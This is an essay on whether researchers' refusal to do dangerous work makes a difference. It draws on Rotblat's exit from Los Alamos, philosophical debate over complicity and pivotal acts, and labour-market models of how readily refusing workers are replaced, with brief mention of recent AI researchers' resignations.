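# Replaceability: does it change what gets built when researchers refuse?

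## What the replaceability argument claims

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do a piece of work if a given person refused it. The question comes up wherever people suspect that their work is dangerous, as in nuclear and chemical weapons laboratories, companies that sell software to armies, and lately the companies that train the most capable AI models. Refusal here means declining, quitting or withholding technical work on moral or safety grounds, or credibly threatening to do so. People who consider it often hear that it is pointless because a willing colleague will replace them. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, for example, refused to keep working on the atomic bomb. The work went on without him, and historians still argue about why he left.

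### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Rotblat, a Pole working under James Chadwick at Liverpool, had been troubled by the possibility of an atomic bomb since early 1939. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, a 1989 conversation with the historian Martin Sherwin, he recalled asking his old professor in Warsaw, Ludwik Wertenstein, whether he should work on one. Wertenstein would not advise him but said he would not do it himself. Rotblat went ahead because he thought only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using a German bomb. Early in 1944 he joined the British team at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project laboratory that designed the bomb, where he worked mainly on an experiment to measure the gamma rays that accompany fission.

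In *Rotblat Account*, an excerpt from a 1985 essay, Rotblat writes that his first shock came in March 1944, when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner at the Chadwicks' that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Toward the end of the year, Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned their own project (he later recalled that Chadwick told him in October). He no longer had a reason to be there, so he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

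This standard story may be too simple. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports the view of Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown that the British partly pushed Rotblat out. French scientists on the project wanted to return to Paris and see their former chief, a known Communist. Groves objected, and Chadwick had an interest in calming him by removing non-British citizens from the British team. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. In a comment under Wellerstein's post, Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, adds that some eight months passed between the dinner and the departure, so the news about Germany looks like the stronger cause. Brown's account and Rotblat's can both be true, since Rotblat may have wanted to leave on principle while Chadwick found it convenient to let him go.

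Less than seven months after Rotblat sailed, Los Alamos tested an atomic bomb in the desert near Alamogordo, and in August 1945 American aircraft dropped two on Japan. Neither Rotblat's account nor Wellerstein's mentions any delay caused by his departure.

His colleagues, though, could not react to his reasons, because they never heard them at the time. Security officers had compiled a dossier portraying him as a Soviet spy. He showed that it was nonsense, but the intelligence chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so he and Chadwick agreed to say he was worried about his wife in Poland. According to Norris, Groves also tried to limit the spread of the news about Germany, to keep the scientists working. Habitual secrecy might explain the order to Rotblat. But if Norris is right about the news, Groves did not take his scientists' willingness for granted, and Rotblat's silent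 exit is poor evidence of what effect an open one would have had.

Rotblat also recorded why others stayed. Most often they told him they wanted to see whether the theory was right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. He thought the majority had no scruples about the project. His list does not include the replacement excuse, "if I don't do it, someone else will."

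Back in Britain he moved his research to medical physics. He helped set up the Atomic Scientists Association, which sent an exhibition about nuclear energy around the country by train. He also worked with Bertrand Russell on the 1955 manifesto that led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met to discuss nuclear weapons. The Norwegian Nobel Committee divided the 1995 Peace Prize between him and Pugwash for their efforts to reduce the role of nuclear arms in international politics (*Press release*, 1995). A review of Brown's biography, Times Higher Education's *Keeper of the Nuclear Conscience* (2012), counts him among the few physicists who, after decades of frustration, influenced what governments thought and did about disarmament.

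All this is hard to credit to the moral standing that Rotblat gained by leaving, because according to Wellerstein the public apparently learned of his departure only from the 1985 essay, when Pugwash was nearly thirty years old. For most of his campaigning life, his authority rested on his work at Los Alamos and on what he did afterwards. The departure made him a symbol only late in his life, though before he received the prize. Brown also points out that for some years after the war Rotblat went on teaching nuclear physics to people he knew would work on Britain's atomic programme.

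### The argument in premises

Set out step by step, the argument against refusing runs like this:

1. The employer wants the work done.
2. Other people are willing and able to do it.
3. They would do it as well and as soon.
4. So a refusal changes only who does the work.

The argument concludes that a refusal has little or no counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the refusal. The premises are factual claims, and each can hold for some jobs but not others.

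The replaceability argument assumes that the employer wants the work done. This was about as true of the Manhattan Project as it ever is, since a government at war spent some two billion dollars on it. In other cases the employer's desire can be weak. A company may value a military contract less than the goodwill of its engineers, and a government may not yet have made up its mind. Technology workers' protests since 2018 and American scientists' advice against the hydrogen bomb in 1949 bear mostly on this premise, because in both cases the objectors tried to change what the employer wanted.

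The Manhattan Project's employment records strongly support the premise that willing and able substitutes were available, at least for most jobs. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses the Army's postwar personnel report. Employment peaked at 125,310, but the contractors made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, and over 560,000 people left. Turnover averaged 20 per cent a month among construction workers at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, with three resignations for every dismissal. Among the operators who ran the plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, it averaged 6.6 per cent. The project continually replaced the people who left and still produced a bomb on a wartime schedule. According to the Manhattan District's *General Personnel*, the Army's history of the hiring, it did this during a critical labour shortage and in competition with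 other war programmes.

Those figures don't apply to the physicists. Los Alamos had a couple of thousand people at most and barely shows on Wellerstein's graph of employment. In November 1946 Groves wrote to the head of the new Atomic Energy Commission that he had cleared certain people despite considerable doubt about their loyalty, generally because their scientific or technical knowledge was vital to the mission. Groves was obsessed with security and would not have done this if he had had equally good candidates available. As Wellerstein notes, though, Groves had a motive to excuse himself, so the letter is not neutral testimony. Replaceability depends on the job and the moment, and within one project it can range from nearly complete to quite low.

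Economists measure part of this with supply elasticity, the percentage by which the number of willing workers rises when pay rises by one per cent. The lower it is, the more an employer must spend to replace someone who refuses, even if qualified substitutes exist. Surveys and laboratory experiments can test willingness more directly, by measuring how many people will do a harmful task and whether they do it more readily when they believe that somebody else would.

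A stronger requirement is that substitutes do the work as well and as soon as the researchers who refuse would have. People who use the argument tend to overlook this. A new hire may need a year to learn what their predecessor knew. The best evidence comes from cases where death, expulsion or war suddenly removed scientists from a field and researchers could measure how its output changed.

People in AI companies often make a different argument that sounds similar. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote in a post that his former colleagues believe "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves" (reproduced in the Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’*, 2026). This is Coxon's description, not the company's. Someone who expects a more reckless substitute rejects the usual premise that the substitute would do the work equally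 well. They are claiming that refusing has a large counterfactual effect, for the worse, rather than no effect. Whether this is true depends on who replaces the people who leave, and on the selection effect, which is the change in a group's outlook caused by who leaves and who joins.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if a refusal does nothing except take away one worker. A refusal can also change what the employer wants, what colleagues are willing to do, or what the public knows, and the person who refuses will do other work instead (in Rotblat's case, medicine and disarmament). Philosophers separately dispute whether the argument, if sound, would excuse taking part.

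### Forms of refusal

An employer's loss depends a good deal on how people refuse. The loss is mildest when a scientist never joins, because the employer loses a possible recruit while it can still look for others. Marnham, in *Shadow of the Bomb*, names Max Born and Lise Meitner among the leading physicists who refused any part in the wartime bomb. Someone who resigns halfway takes away knowledge that a newcomer must rebuild, but also gives up any say in what follows. Someone who declines a single task stays and can keep arguing, but the manager can give the task to a colleague.

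When a group threatens to resign together, its members are still at work, and the employer can avoid losing them by giving way. For the threat to work, the employer has to believe it and the loss has to be large. Strikers stop work but mean to keep their jobs, which limits how long most of them can hold out. Scientists who advise against a project withhold their endorsement but may still be willing to work on it. They may be able to stop the project before there is any vacancy to fill, if the people in charge want their opinion.

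Whether people refuse individually or collectively matters more than any of these distinctions. Suppose a laboratory needs 50 specialists, and 60 people are able and willing to do the work. If one refuses, 59 remain and the laboratory fills every post. Nobody is pivotal, meaning that nobody's choice alone changes the outcome. If 11 refuse, 49 remain and a post stays empty, even though each of the 11 could have truthfully said beforehand that refusing alone would achieve nothing. In general, with N willing people and n posts, refusals leave posts empty when their number exceeds N − n. The employer can respond by raising pay to increase N, or by redesigning the work to reduce n.

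Rotblat's appeal for refusal implicitly relied on scientists refusing together. In his *Nobel Peace Prize Acceptance Speech*, Rotblat (1995) read out a statement by Hans Bethe, who had directed the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Bethe held that "individual scientists can still influence this process by withholding their skills", and called on scientists in all countries to stop work on weapons of mass destruction. Rotblat added that the arms race would be over if all of them heeded the call. That is surely right, but it leaves open what would happen if only a tenth of them did. The replaceability argument concerns the scientist who has no assurance that the others will refuse.

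### What a refusal can change

People who say that a refusal "failed" usually mean that the work went ahead. That is one outcome among several, and a fair accounting has to look for all of them:

- The employer cancels the work, and nobody else takes it up.
- The work finishes later than it would have.
- The employer pays more for it, in wages, recruitment or the time of its managers.
- The substitutes do it worse. With a weapon, the person who refused may welcome this. With a system that can cause accidents, worse work may mean more danger.
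- Another company, laboratory or country does it instead. Seen from inside the first employer this looks just like cancellation.
- A norm changes, so that people in the field come to regard the work as something a decent colleague does not do.
- The refusal makes a change of policy legitimate, by giving officials grounds or political cover for a restriction that they would not otherwise have imposed.

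Delay is usually undervalued. In his Nobel lecture, Rotblat conceded that countries that had disarmed could rebuild their nuclear weapons in a crisis, but argued that disarmament would still be worthwhile because rebuilding takes considerable time, during which the dispute might be settled. The same reasoning applies to a refusal that delays a project by six months, if someone makes use of that time.

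Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on whether the project was cancelled, delayed or relocated, or on its cost or quality. Any effect on norms and policy came decades later and is hard to separate from the effects of everything else he and Pugwash did.

### Why the counterfactual is hard to judge

Any claim about whether Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos made a difference to the bomb compares what happened with an imagined history in which he stayed. Since nobody can observe that history, the best researchers can do is compare similar groups, some of which lost people and some of which did not. Weapons programmes are rarely similar enough to compare in this way.

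Employers also seldom say why they changed course. A company that admits it dropped a contract because of a staff revolt shows its staff that revolts work, so it would rather cite budgets or strategy, which are sometimes the real reasons. The record can be poor even on the side of the person who refuses. The official reason for Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos was a cover story, he gave his own account only forty years later, and the box of papers he took with him disappeared on the train to New York.

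The remembered cases of moral refusal may not be the only ones. *Retrospective*, Holdren's obituary in the journal *Science*, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the bomb project on moral grounds, and he may have been. The Army's figures for resignations from construction work at Hanford, as Wellerstein gives them, attribute all of them to illness, moving away, another job, poor conditions, the draft or wages, and none to conscience. That is partly because the vast majority of workers did not know what the project was for, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?*, and so had no moral reason to refuse. But a similar table for Los Alamos would have listed Rotblat's own reason for leaving as family worries.

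The same filter applies today. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* (2026) lists researchers who left OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024 onwards, most of them with a public warning. Such a list cannot include someone who turned down an offer and told nobody, or a project that a manager never proposed because the right people would not have worked on it. Preventing a project in this way would be the most complete success a refusal could have. The list also misses unsuccessful refusals in which someone leaves without saying why and is quickly replaced. It is therefore not obvious whether the famous cases make refusal look more effective than it is, or less.

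## Philosophers on doing what someone else would do anyway

If the factual premises of the replaceability argument are true, a refusal changes only who does the work. Whether that makes it acceptable to take the job is a separate question, which philosophers have debated since the 1970s, often using the example of an invented chemist called George.

### George and the weapons laboratory

In 1973, the English philosopher Bernard Williams invented the case of a chemist called George. In *Against Utilitarianism*, George has a new doctorate, poor health and small children, who suffer because his wife has to go out to work. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the research will continue regardless,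 and that if George refuses, the job will go to a rival without scruples who would push the research much harder.

A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total effect on everyone's well-being, seems bound to tell George to accept. His family gains, and the weapons advance more slowly. The case favours taking the job more than the usual replacement excuse does, because the substitute is both certain and worse. (Coxon attributed similar reasoning to his former colleagues at Anthropic.)

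Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a set of course notes, distinguishes Williams's two complaints about this reasoning. The first is about negative responsibility, the doctrine that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. This doctrine makes George responsible for his rival's zeal. Williams puts more stress on the second complaint, which is about integrity, or roughly, acting from one's own deepest commitments. If George has to drop his opposition to chemical weapons whenever someone else's plans mean that dropping it would have better results, that opposition was hardly a commitment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, Williams asks in much of his work how moral theory can avoid alienating people from what they most care about.

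Williams concludes that George has a strong reason to decline even though a substitute is certain. He doesn't think such reasons are always decisive. In his companion case, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and a traveller, Jim, can save nineteen by shooting one himself. Williams supposes that Jim should probably shoot, but he objects to a theory that makes the answer obvious.

### Two ways of making no difference

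*It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (Glover, 1975) starts with a scientist much like George. The scientist agrees that his country would be better off without chemical weapons research but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover observes that if this is a good defence, it also works for a contract killer or a gas chamber supervisor, since someone will always take those jobs too. Few people would accept the defence from them, but it is hard to refute if you judge acts by their consequences.

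The harm in the scientist's case happens in full whether or not he takes part. Glover contrasts this with harm made up of many shares, each too small to notice. In a power shortage, someone who leaves a heater on may lengthen everybody's blackout by a hundredth of a second, which is real but imperceptible. An election, unlike a power shortage, has what he calls an absolute threshold. A candidate one vote short loses outright, and a vote that doesn't carry anyone across the threshold has no effect on the result.

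Glover argues that imperceptible shares of a harm count. He imagines 100 armed bandits who descend on a village and each steal one villager's dinner. The next week they have moral doubts, so every bandit takes a single bean from every bowl instead. Each bowl holds 100 beans. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers all go hungry as before. Glover concludes that when 100 acts together cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

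The principle would apply to a hundred engineers who each make a missile imperceptibly more accurate. It doesn't touch the scientist with a willing substitute, because the whole harm would occur without him. Against the scientist Glover appeals to side effects:

- He could do useful research instead, whereas the other applicants probably weren't choosing their work for its usefulness.
- If he takes the post, colleagues who respect him will think better of weapons research. A refusal on principle does a little to discredit it, and leaves him free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite.
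- If he takes the post meaning to work slowly, he has to deceive his employer continually, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

Glover thinks this is usually enough to tip the balance against the job, but he concedes that a scientist nobody listens to, with a large family and no other prospects, might do more good by accepting it.

Glover names the principle of refusing regardless of what others would do after the Soviet dissident Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that the lie might even come to rule the world, but not through him. Glover admires people who live by this principle but doubts that it is a sound guide, because others may suffer when they avoid doing wrong themselves. He would think well of Jim if he simply could not bring himself to shoot, but badly of him if he declined because he had read Williams on integrity.

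### One refusal in fifty

Glover's scientist knows that a substitute is waiting. Most people who consider refusing are less sure, and Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that their uncertainty changes the answer. His example is a butcher who orders 25 more chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases don't affect the order. But for a customer who has no idea how many chickens will be sold that day, there is a one in 25 chance that the total, including their own purchase, will be an exact multiple of 25. If it is, not buying would have spared 25 birds. On average, then, buying a chicken causes one chicken's suffering.

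The same reasoning applies to refusals. Say that a weapons project will kill 1,000 people unless 50 researchers refuse to work on it. One researcher's refusal is pivotal only if exactly 49 others refuse. If she treats every number of other refusals from 0 to 49 as equally likely, her chance of being pivotal is 1/50, and the expected benefit of refusing is

1/50 × 1,000 lives = 20 lives.

That is a lot to weigh against a lost salary, even though her refusal will most likely achieve nothing. But the figure depends on her being uncertain in a particular way. If she thought any number from 0 to 199 was equally likely, her chance would be 1/200 and the expected benefit five lives. The butcher's customers don't face this problem because he reorders at every multiple of 25, whereas a project stops only once.

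Kagan accepts that the argument fails for someone who knows the count. If reliable informants tell a customer that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day, she knows her purchase will be the 67th, and a consequentialist can't object to it, except perhaps because it encourages others. So if a substitute is certain, Kagan's reasoning helps George no more than Glover's does, and possibly less.

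Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that people usually know enough to see that the chance is far smaller than Kagan's arithmetic implies. In his example, a man prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000 of them. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. A customer who knows the sales history has virtually no chance of being the buyer who crosses that threshold. Budolfson argues that real supply chains have similar, reliable slack at every stage, which absorbs one person's choice. For example, some meat goes out of date and ends up as dog food.

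An employer with spare candidates can also absorb some refusals. Suppose the researcher has 200 colleagues who decide independently, each with the same probability p of refusing. The chance that exactly 49 of them refuse is C(200, 49) × p⁴⁹ × (1 − p)¹⁵¹, where C(200, 49) is the number of ways to pick 49 people out of 200.

| Each colleague's chance of refusing | Expected refusals among colleagues | Her chance of being pivotal |
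|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 1 in 540 million |
| 15% | 30 | 1 in 7,100 |
| 20% | 40 | 1 in 51 |
| 25% | 50 | 1 in 15 |

If the employer also keeps ten candidates in reserve, so that 60 people must refuse before the project stops, the chance in the 20 per cent row drops from 1 in 51 to about 1 in 2,700. Budolfson is right that a rule of one in fifty can be far too optimistic. But he also argues that the chance depends mostly on how far the expected number of refusals is from the threshold, which means the rule can be too pessimistic as well. When about 50 colleagues are likely to refuse, one more refusal is worth over three times what the simple rule suggests.

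Julia Nefsky's criticism is more fundamental. She works on what she calls collective impact, where many people's acts together matter although no single act seems to (Nefsky 2016, *Featured Philosop-her*). Kagan holds that every such case must contain a threshold. He imagines a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which raises the current imperceptibly. He argues that the victim's answer to "are you in pain?" must change somewhere between no current and agony, so at least one switch makes a perceptible difference. Nefsky disputes this in her reply to Kagan. She proposes that an act can help to bring about an outcome even if it can't make a difference to whether that outcome happens. If so, a researcher could help to stop a project without any appreciable chance of being pivotal, and a calculation like the one above would leave out part of her reason to refuse.

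### Taking the job on purpose

Williams and Glover look for reasons to turn the weapons job down. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, uses replaceability to argue that people should often take morally controversial jobs, a category in which he includes work for companies in the arms industry. (He excludes what he calls reprehensible careers, such as contract killing.)

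MacAskill begins with Sophie, a graduate choosing between charity work at $50,000 a year and a lucrative career at $150,000, two thirds of which she would give away. If she would save ten lives a week at the charity and her replacement would save nine, she adds one. But her donations would not happen without her, because the typical person in a lucrative job gives little, so the lucrative job does more good. He then supposes that this job is with a petrochemical company. Someone else would take it if she didn't, and MacAskill sees no reason to think that she would cause more carbon dioxide emissions than that person. So nobody is worse off, and the people her donations help are better off. He compares her to Jim.

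In other jobs, such as speculating in wheat as a financial trader, she makes different choices from those her replacement would have made, and so harms different people. MacAskill thinks this can still be acceptable if she foresees the harm without intending it, and either does less harm than her replacement or donates enough to outweigh the harm by a wide margin. His historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept them inefficient, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews.

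MacAskill grants that Williams may be right about George, but he argues that many graduates have no deep commitment against a given industry, and that others have one only because they mistakenly think working there must do harm. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to fund Marx, and MacAskill sees integrity in that.

The argument applies much less well to weapons research than to oil or finance. A weapons scientist can't easily call the harm an unintended side effect when the employer is paying for the ability to cause it. MacAskill's remark about charities also weakens his argument here. If an employer selects well, the replacement will be slightly worse at the job, so a talented scientist who accepts a weapons post makes the weapon better than it would have been. She could hold back as Schindler did, but that would require the permanent deception that worried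 Glover.

Work by people close to MacAskill also weakens the general claim. In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Benjamin Todd (2012) pointed out that replacement happens in chains, since whoever takes the vacant job usually leaves another one, so comparing two people misses most of the effects. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that he and MacAskill founded, later told readers in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) that someone who fits a job well probably isn't very replaceable in it. It also advised them to press anyone who uses replaceability to claim that they have little impact.

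### Complicity and the means to harm

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that someone who knowingly and voluntarily contributes to another person's wrong is complicit, even if they don't share the wrongdoer's aims. The contribution need not have been indispensable, as long as it could have been. How complicit they are depends on factors such as how bad the wrong is and how much they contribute.

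This fits an ordinary intuition that the replacement excuse leaves out. If George designs a nerve agent, he has contributed to that weapon, even if a rival would have designed a similar one. Lepora and Goodin allow that complicity can still be the right choice on balance, so George could admit to it and defend his choice by citing his children and the zealous rival.

Budolfson doubts that complicity settles cases like buying a chicken. If one purchase makes no difference to a farm's revenue, it can't be expected to benefit the farmer, so the usual reason for calling the buyer complicit doesn't apply. It is easier to call a researcher complicit, because her employer uses her work even if it could have hired someone else.

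The philosopher John Forge, in *No Consolation For Kalashnikov*, states a rule for weapons designers: it is wrong to knowingly provide the means to harm, unless the harm is justified. He doesn't discuss substitutes there, but the rule seems to apply even if someone else would do the work, since it concerns what the designer provides. George could still argue that the harm is justified, but Forge makes this harder to show by pointing out that a weapon's design outlasts the emergency that seemed to justify it. Mikhail Kalashnikov designed his rifle in 1946 to defend the Soviet Union and lived to see others kill civilians with it. By the same reasoning, George can't count only the harm he expects the laboratory to do in the next few years. Forge also argues that working only on defence doesn't solve the problem, because an aggressor needs to defend himself against retaliation.

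### Refusing together

A group of people may be irreplaceable even if each member could be replaced. MacAskill's reasoning applies to one person at a time and takes everyone else's choices as given. If fifty researchers all followed it, they would fill the laboratory, and each would correctly believe that someone else would otherwise have taken the job.

Glover, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, rejects the obvious response of asking what would happen if everyone refused. He argues that an accurate description of the scientist's act has to mention that an equally qualified person will do the work if the scientist refuses. If everyone in exactly that position refused, the work would still get done, just as it would if he alone refused. Kagan considers whether groups have duties of their own, so that the researchers together do wrong even if none does individually. He finds it unclear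 what a single member should then do, since she is not the group.

Glover's idea of a spiral is more helpful. The number of people who act in some way can affect how many others do the same, as in a run on a currency, when people sell because others are selling. In the example of the 200 colleagues, if the researcher's open refusal raises each colleague's chance of refusing from 15 to 20 per cent, the chance that at least 49 of them join her rises from about 0.03 per cent to about 7 per cent. Nearly all the expected value of her refusal then comes from its effect on other people, and she loses that effect if she leaves as quietly as Rotblat did. The increase of five percentage points is invented, and Glover warns that nobody can say where a spiral will start or how fast it will grow.

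Researchers who keep working may also be unfair to colleagues who refuse. Glover distinguishes someone who stops helping to push a car, and so makes the others push harder, from someone who doesn't vote, which makes no extra work for the other voters. Pomona College (2019) notes the objection that shirking is unfair whether or not it burdens anyone. Researchers who keep working while colleagues refuse look more like the person who stops pushing, because their work helps the employer wait until the others give in.

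Forge proposes that researchers should do weapons work only under an immediate threat of aggression, which is close to the rule Rotblat followed. They should also form a collective that keeps the patents on its members' designs and licenses them to the state until the danger has passed, after which the remaining weapons would be destroyed. Forge admits this may be utopian. A government could ignore the collective if enough competent people stayed outside it, and their number would depend partly on how much the government was willing to pay.

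## The economics of replacing a researcher who refuses

When some researchers refuse, an employer can offer more money to attract others, as the government could when facing Forge's collective. Economists have a standard model of how much more the employer must offer and how much work still goes undone.

### When some workers withdraw

Suppose a labour market has many employers and many workers of about the same skill, and some of the workers refuse to do a particular job at any pay. Employers are now short of people, so they bid pay up. Higher pay attracts workers who used to prefer something else, but employers also drop some posts as too expensive. Pay stops rising once the number of willing workers matches the number of posts employers still want to fill.

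Supply elasticity measures how strongly workers respond to pay. Its counterpart, demand elasticity, is the percentage by which the number of workers an employer wants falls when pay rises by one per cent. Call them s and d, and write both as positive numbers. If x per cent of the workers withdraw and pay then rises by g per cent:

- the number of willing workers changes by −x + s × g per cent;
- the number of workers that employers want changes by −d × g per cent.

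These have to be equal, so

g = x / (s + d).

Employment falls by d × g per cent. Dividing that by x gives the share of the withdrawn labour that nobody replaces:

share lost = d / (s + d).

Suppose that 10 per cent of researchers refuse and that d, the elasticity of demand for researchers, is 0.5. If s, the elasticity of supply, is 2, which is plausible when people can easily move in from neighbouring industries, pay rises by 10/(2 + 0.5) = 4 per cent. That attracts 8 per cent more workers, so employment falls by 2 per cent and a fifth of the withdrawn labour is not replaced. If s is 0.25, as it might be for a speciality that takes years to learn, pay rises by 10/(0.25 + 0.5), or about 13 per cent. That attracts only about 3 per cent more workers, so two thirds of the withdrawn labour is not replaced.

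| Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | Rise in pay if 10% refuse | Fall in employment | Share of withdrawn labour lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4% | 2% | one fifth |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 13% | 7% | two thirds |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 20% | 5% | half |
| 2 | 0 | 5% | none | none |
| 0.25 | 0 | 40% | none | none |

The last two rows describe an employer set on a fixed headcount, such as a government that wants a certain number of weapons scientists whatever they cost. It replaces everyone who refuses, but it pays more. (The formula is only accurate for small changes. If supply elasticity stays at 0.25 throughout, the exact rise in the last row is 52 per cent.)

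The extra cost can be large because the employer may have to raise every researcher's pay to attract replacements. Suppose a company has 100 researchers earning $500,000 each, and it replaces all ten who refuse. With a supply elasticity of 2, the pay bill rises by $2.5 million, or $250,000 per replacement on top of the salary. With an elasticity of 0.25, it rises by $20 million, or $2 million per replacement. If the company can pay newcomers more without the others finding out, the extra cost is a tenth as large.

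Scarce skills don't guarantee that a refusal stops work. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, a 2014 analysis that MacAskill and Todd requested, notes that specialised skills also make demand less elastic, because the employer has no good alternative to hiring people who have them. If supply and demand are equally inelastic, as in the third row, half the withdrawn labour is lost. The analysis suggests that qualified doctors in Britain are roughly in this position.

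Economists have rarely measured these elasticities, so it is hard to be more exact about most occupations. The few estimates that 80,000 Hours cites include two of how nurses' willingness to work at a particular hospital responds to pay. One study puts the elasticity between 1.3 and 3.8, and a later one at 0.1. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, the share lost could be anything from 12 to 83 per cent.

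Other things being equal, a researcher who objects to one company's contract is easier to replace than one who objects to the technology wherever it is built. A single company can recruit from its rivals, so the supply of labour to it is usually elastic. But those hires leave the rivals short of staff, so a whole field that loses people has to recruit from other occupations or train newcomers, which takes years.

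### How 80,000 Hours changed its mind

The model entered the debate about ethical careers late. In its early years, 80,000 Hours sometimes told readers simply to compare themselves with whoever would otherwise get the job. It suggested that the difference a person makes through the work itself is typically near zero, which amounts to setting the share lost in the formula close to zero. It used this as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs.

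Paul Christiano, now better known for AI alignment research, was one of several people who examined the idea more closely. The 2014 analysis credits him with two observations that have opposite implications. The first is that workers in most narrowly defined industries have transferable skills and move when pay changes, so the supply of labor is elastic and one person staying away makes little difference to how much work gets done. The second is that people don't choose jobs for money alone. If they also care about what a job does for others, a small change in pay moves fewer of them, and one person's choice makes more difference.

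80,000 Hours turned these observations into rough estimates of how many extra jobs appear when one more person offers to work in a field:

- close to zero where the number of places is fixed, as in training for British barristers;
- less than half a job in banking or consultancy, where people can easily work elsewhere;
- perhaps between a half and one in charities, where many workers strongly prefer that kind of work;
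- close to one in a few very specialised organisations.

The same calculation applies in reverse when a researcher refuses a job. The estimate for specialised organisations assumes what the analysis calls threshold hiring, in which an employer takes everyone who is good enough and still has vacancies, so a refusal leaves a post empty. Its examples are the charity evaluator GiveWell and the trading firm Jane Street. Ben Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* uses the ratio d/(s + d) to argue that replaceability doesn't hold even at firms that hire in the ordinary way.

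These numbers are averages over many applicants, just as Kagan's figure of one chicken per purchase is an average over many purchases, so Budolfson's objection applies here too. An applicant who knows the employer has many equally good candidates shouldn't use the average.

In 2015 Todd published a correction and an apology on behalf of 80,000 Hours. He still thought that being replaceable reduces the difference a person makes, but he rejected using this to justify ignoring what the job does. The employer might not find anyone else at the same salary, and even if replacement halves a person's effect, taking a very harmful job still does a lot of harm. He said he had delayed the correction because he wanted to write a fuller analysis first, and he feared that the original argument had put people off useful jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours.

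He suggested investigating the particular job instead of offering a new number to replace the old one. He proposed, for example, asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you. The answer may be biased, since a company that wants to hire you has reason to say you are indispensable. Asking how long similar posts have stood empty could be more informative.

### What the formula leaves out

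The calculation so far assumes that all workers are equally skilled. Suppose instead that each replacement does only 80 per cent as much as the person who refused. When supply elasticity is 2, 20 per cent of the withdrawn labour is lost because nobody fills the posts, and another 16 per cent (a fifth of the remaining 80) is lost because the replacements do less. The total is 36 per cent, nearly twice the loss with equally skilled replacements. The employer can recover part of this by asking its existing staff to work longer hours, which the formula also leaves out.

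Hiring also takes time, and whether that delays the project depends on whether the vacancy affects its critical path, the chain of tasks that determines its finishing date. Suppose a refusal delays one task by five months. If that task could run three months late without holding up the rest, the project finishes two months late, but if it could run six months late, the project finishes on time. Refusing just before a deadline can therefore cost an employer far more than refusing at the start, even if the same replacement is eventually hired.

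A small team may also depend entirely on one skill. If five specialists each do something none of the others can, losing one removes a fifth of the staff but may stop all of the work. The employer will then pay almost anything for a substitute, so its demand for that skill is very inelastic. If a substitute exists, the refusal delays the work, probably at great expense to the employer. The work stops for good only if nobody suitable will take the job at any salary, or if the employer decides the whole team is no longer worth the money.

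The formula also assumes that people who refuse leave the market. A researcher who resigns from one weapons or AI company and joins a competitor hasn't reduced the labour available to the field, and she may increase the field's output if she fits the new job better. Her old employer is still worse off, which may be all she wants if she objects to something only that employer does. If she objects to the technology itself, the effect of her resignation also depends on what her new colleagues do with her help.

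The formula also leaves out the chain of vacancies that Todd described in 2012. If a researcher refuses a job at a weapons laboratory and higher pay draws a chemist out of cancer research to fill it, medicine loses a chemist as a result of the refusal.

### Extra pay for work that people find immoral

If many people dislike a job on moral grounds, employers should have to pay more to fill it, and economists call the extra pay a compensating differential. *What price the moral high ground?* (Robert Frank, 1996) compares two copywriters with otherwise identical jobs. One advertises a product that causes serious health problems, and the other writes for the charity United Way. If both jobs paid the same, too many people would apply to the charity and too few to the other employer, which would have to offer more.

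Frank looked for this difference in the salaries of Cornell University graduates. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2020) reports that students in a business ethics class rated the social responsibility of the graduates' most common occupations and employers. Frank then compared these ratings with reported salaries, adjusting for factors such as grades, subject and gender. Graduates in jobs rated less socially responsible earned more. According to Frank, even crude measures of moral satisfaction explained more of the differences in pay than the measures of education and skill economists usually use. But Cornell graduates are an unusual group, and jobs that look irresponsible may pay well for other reasons.

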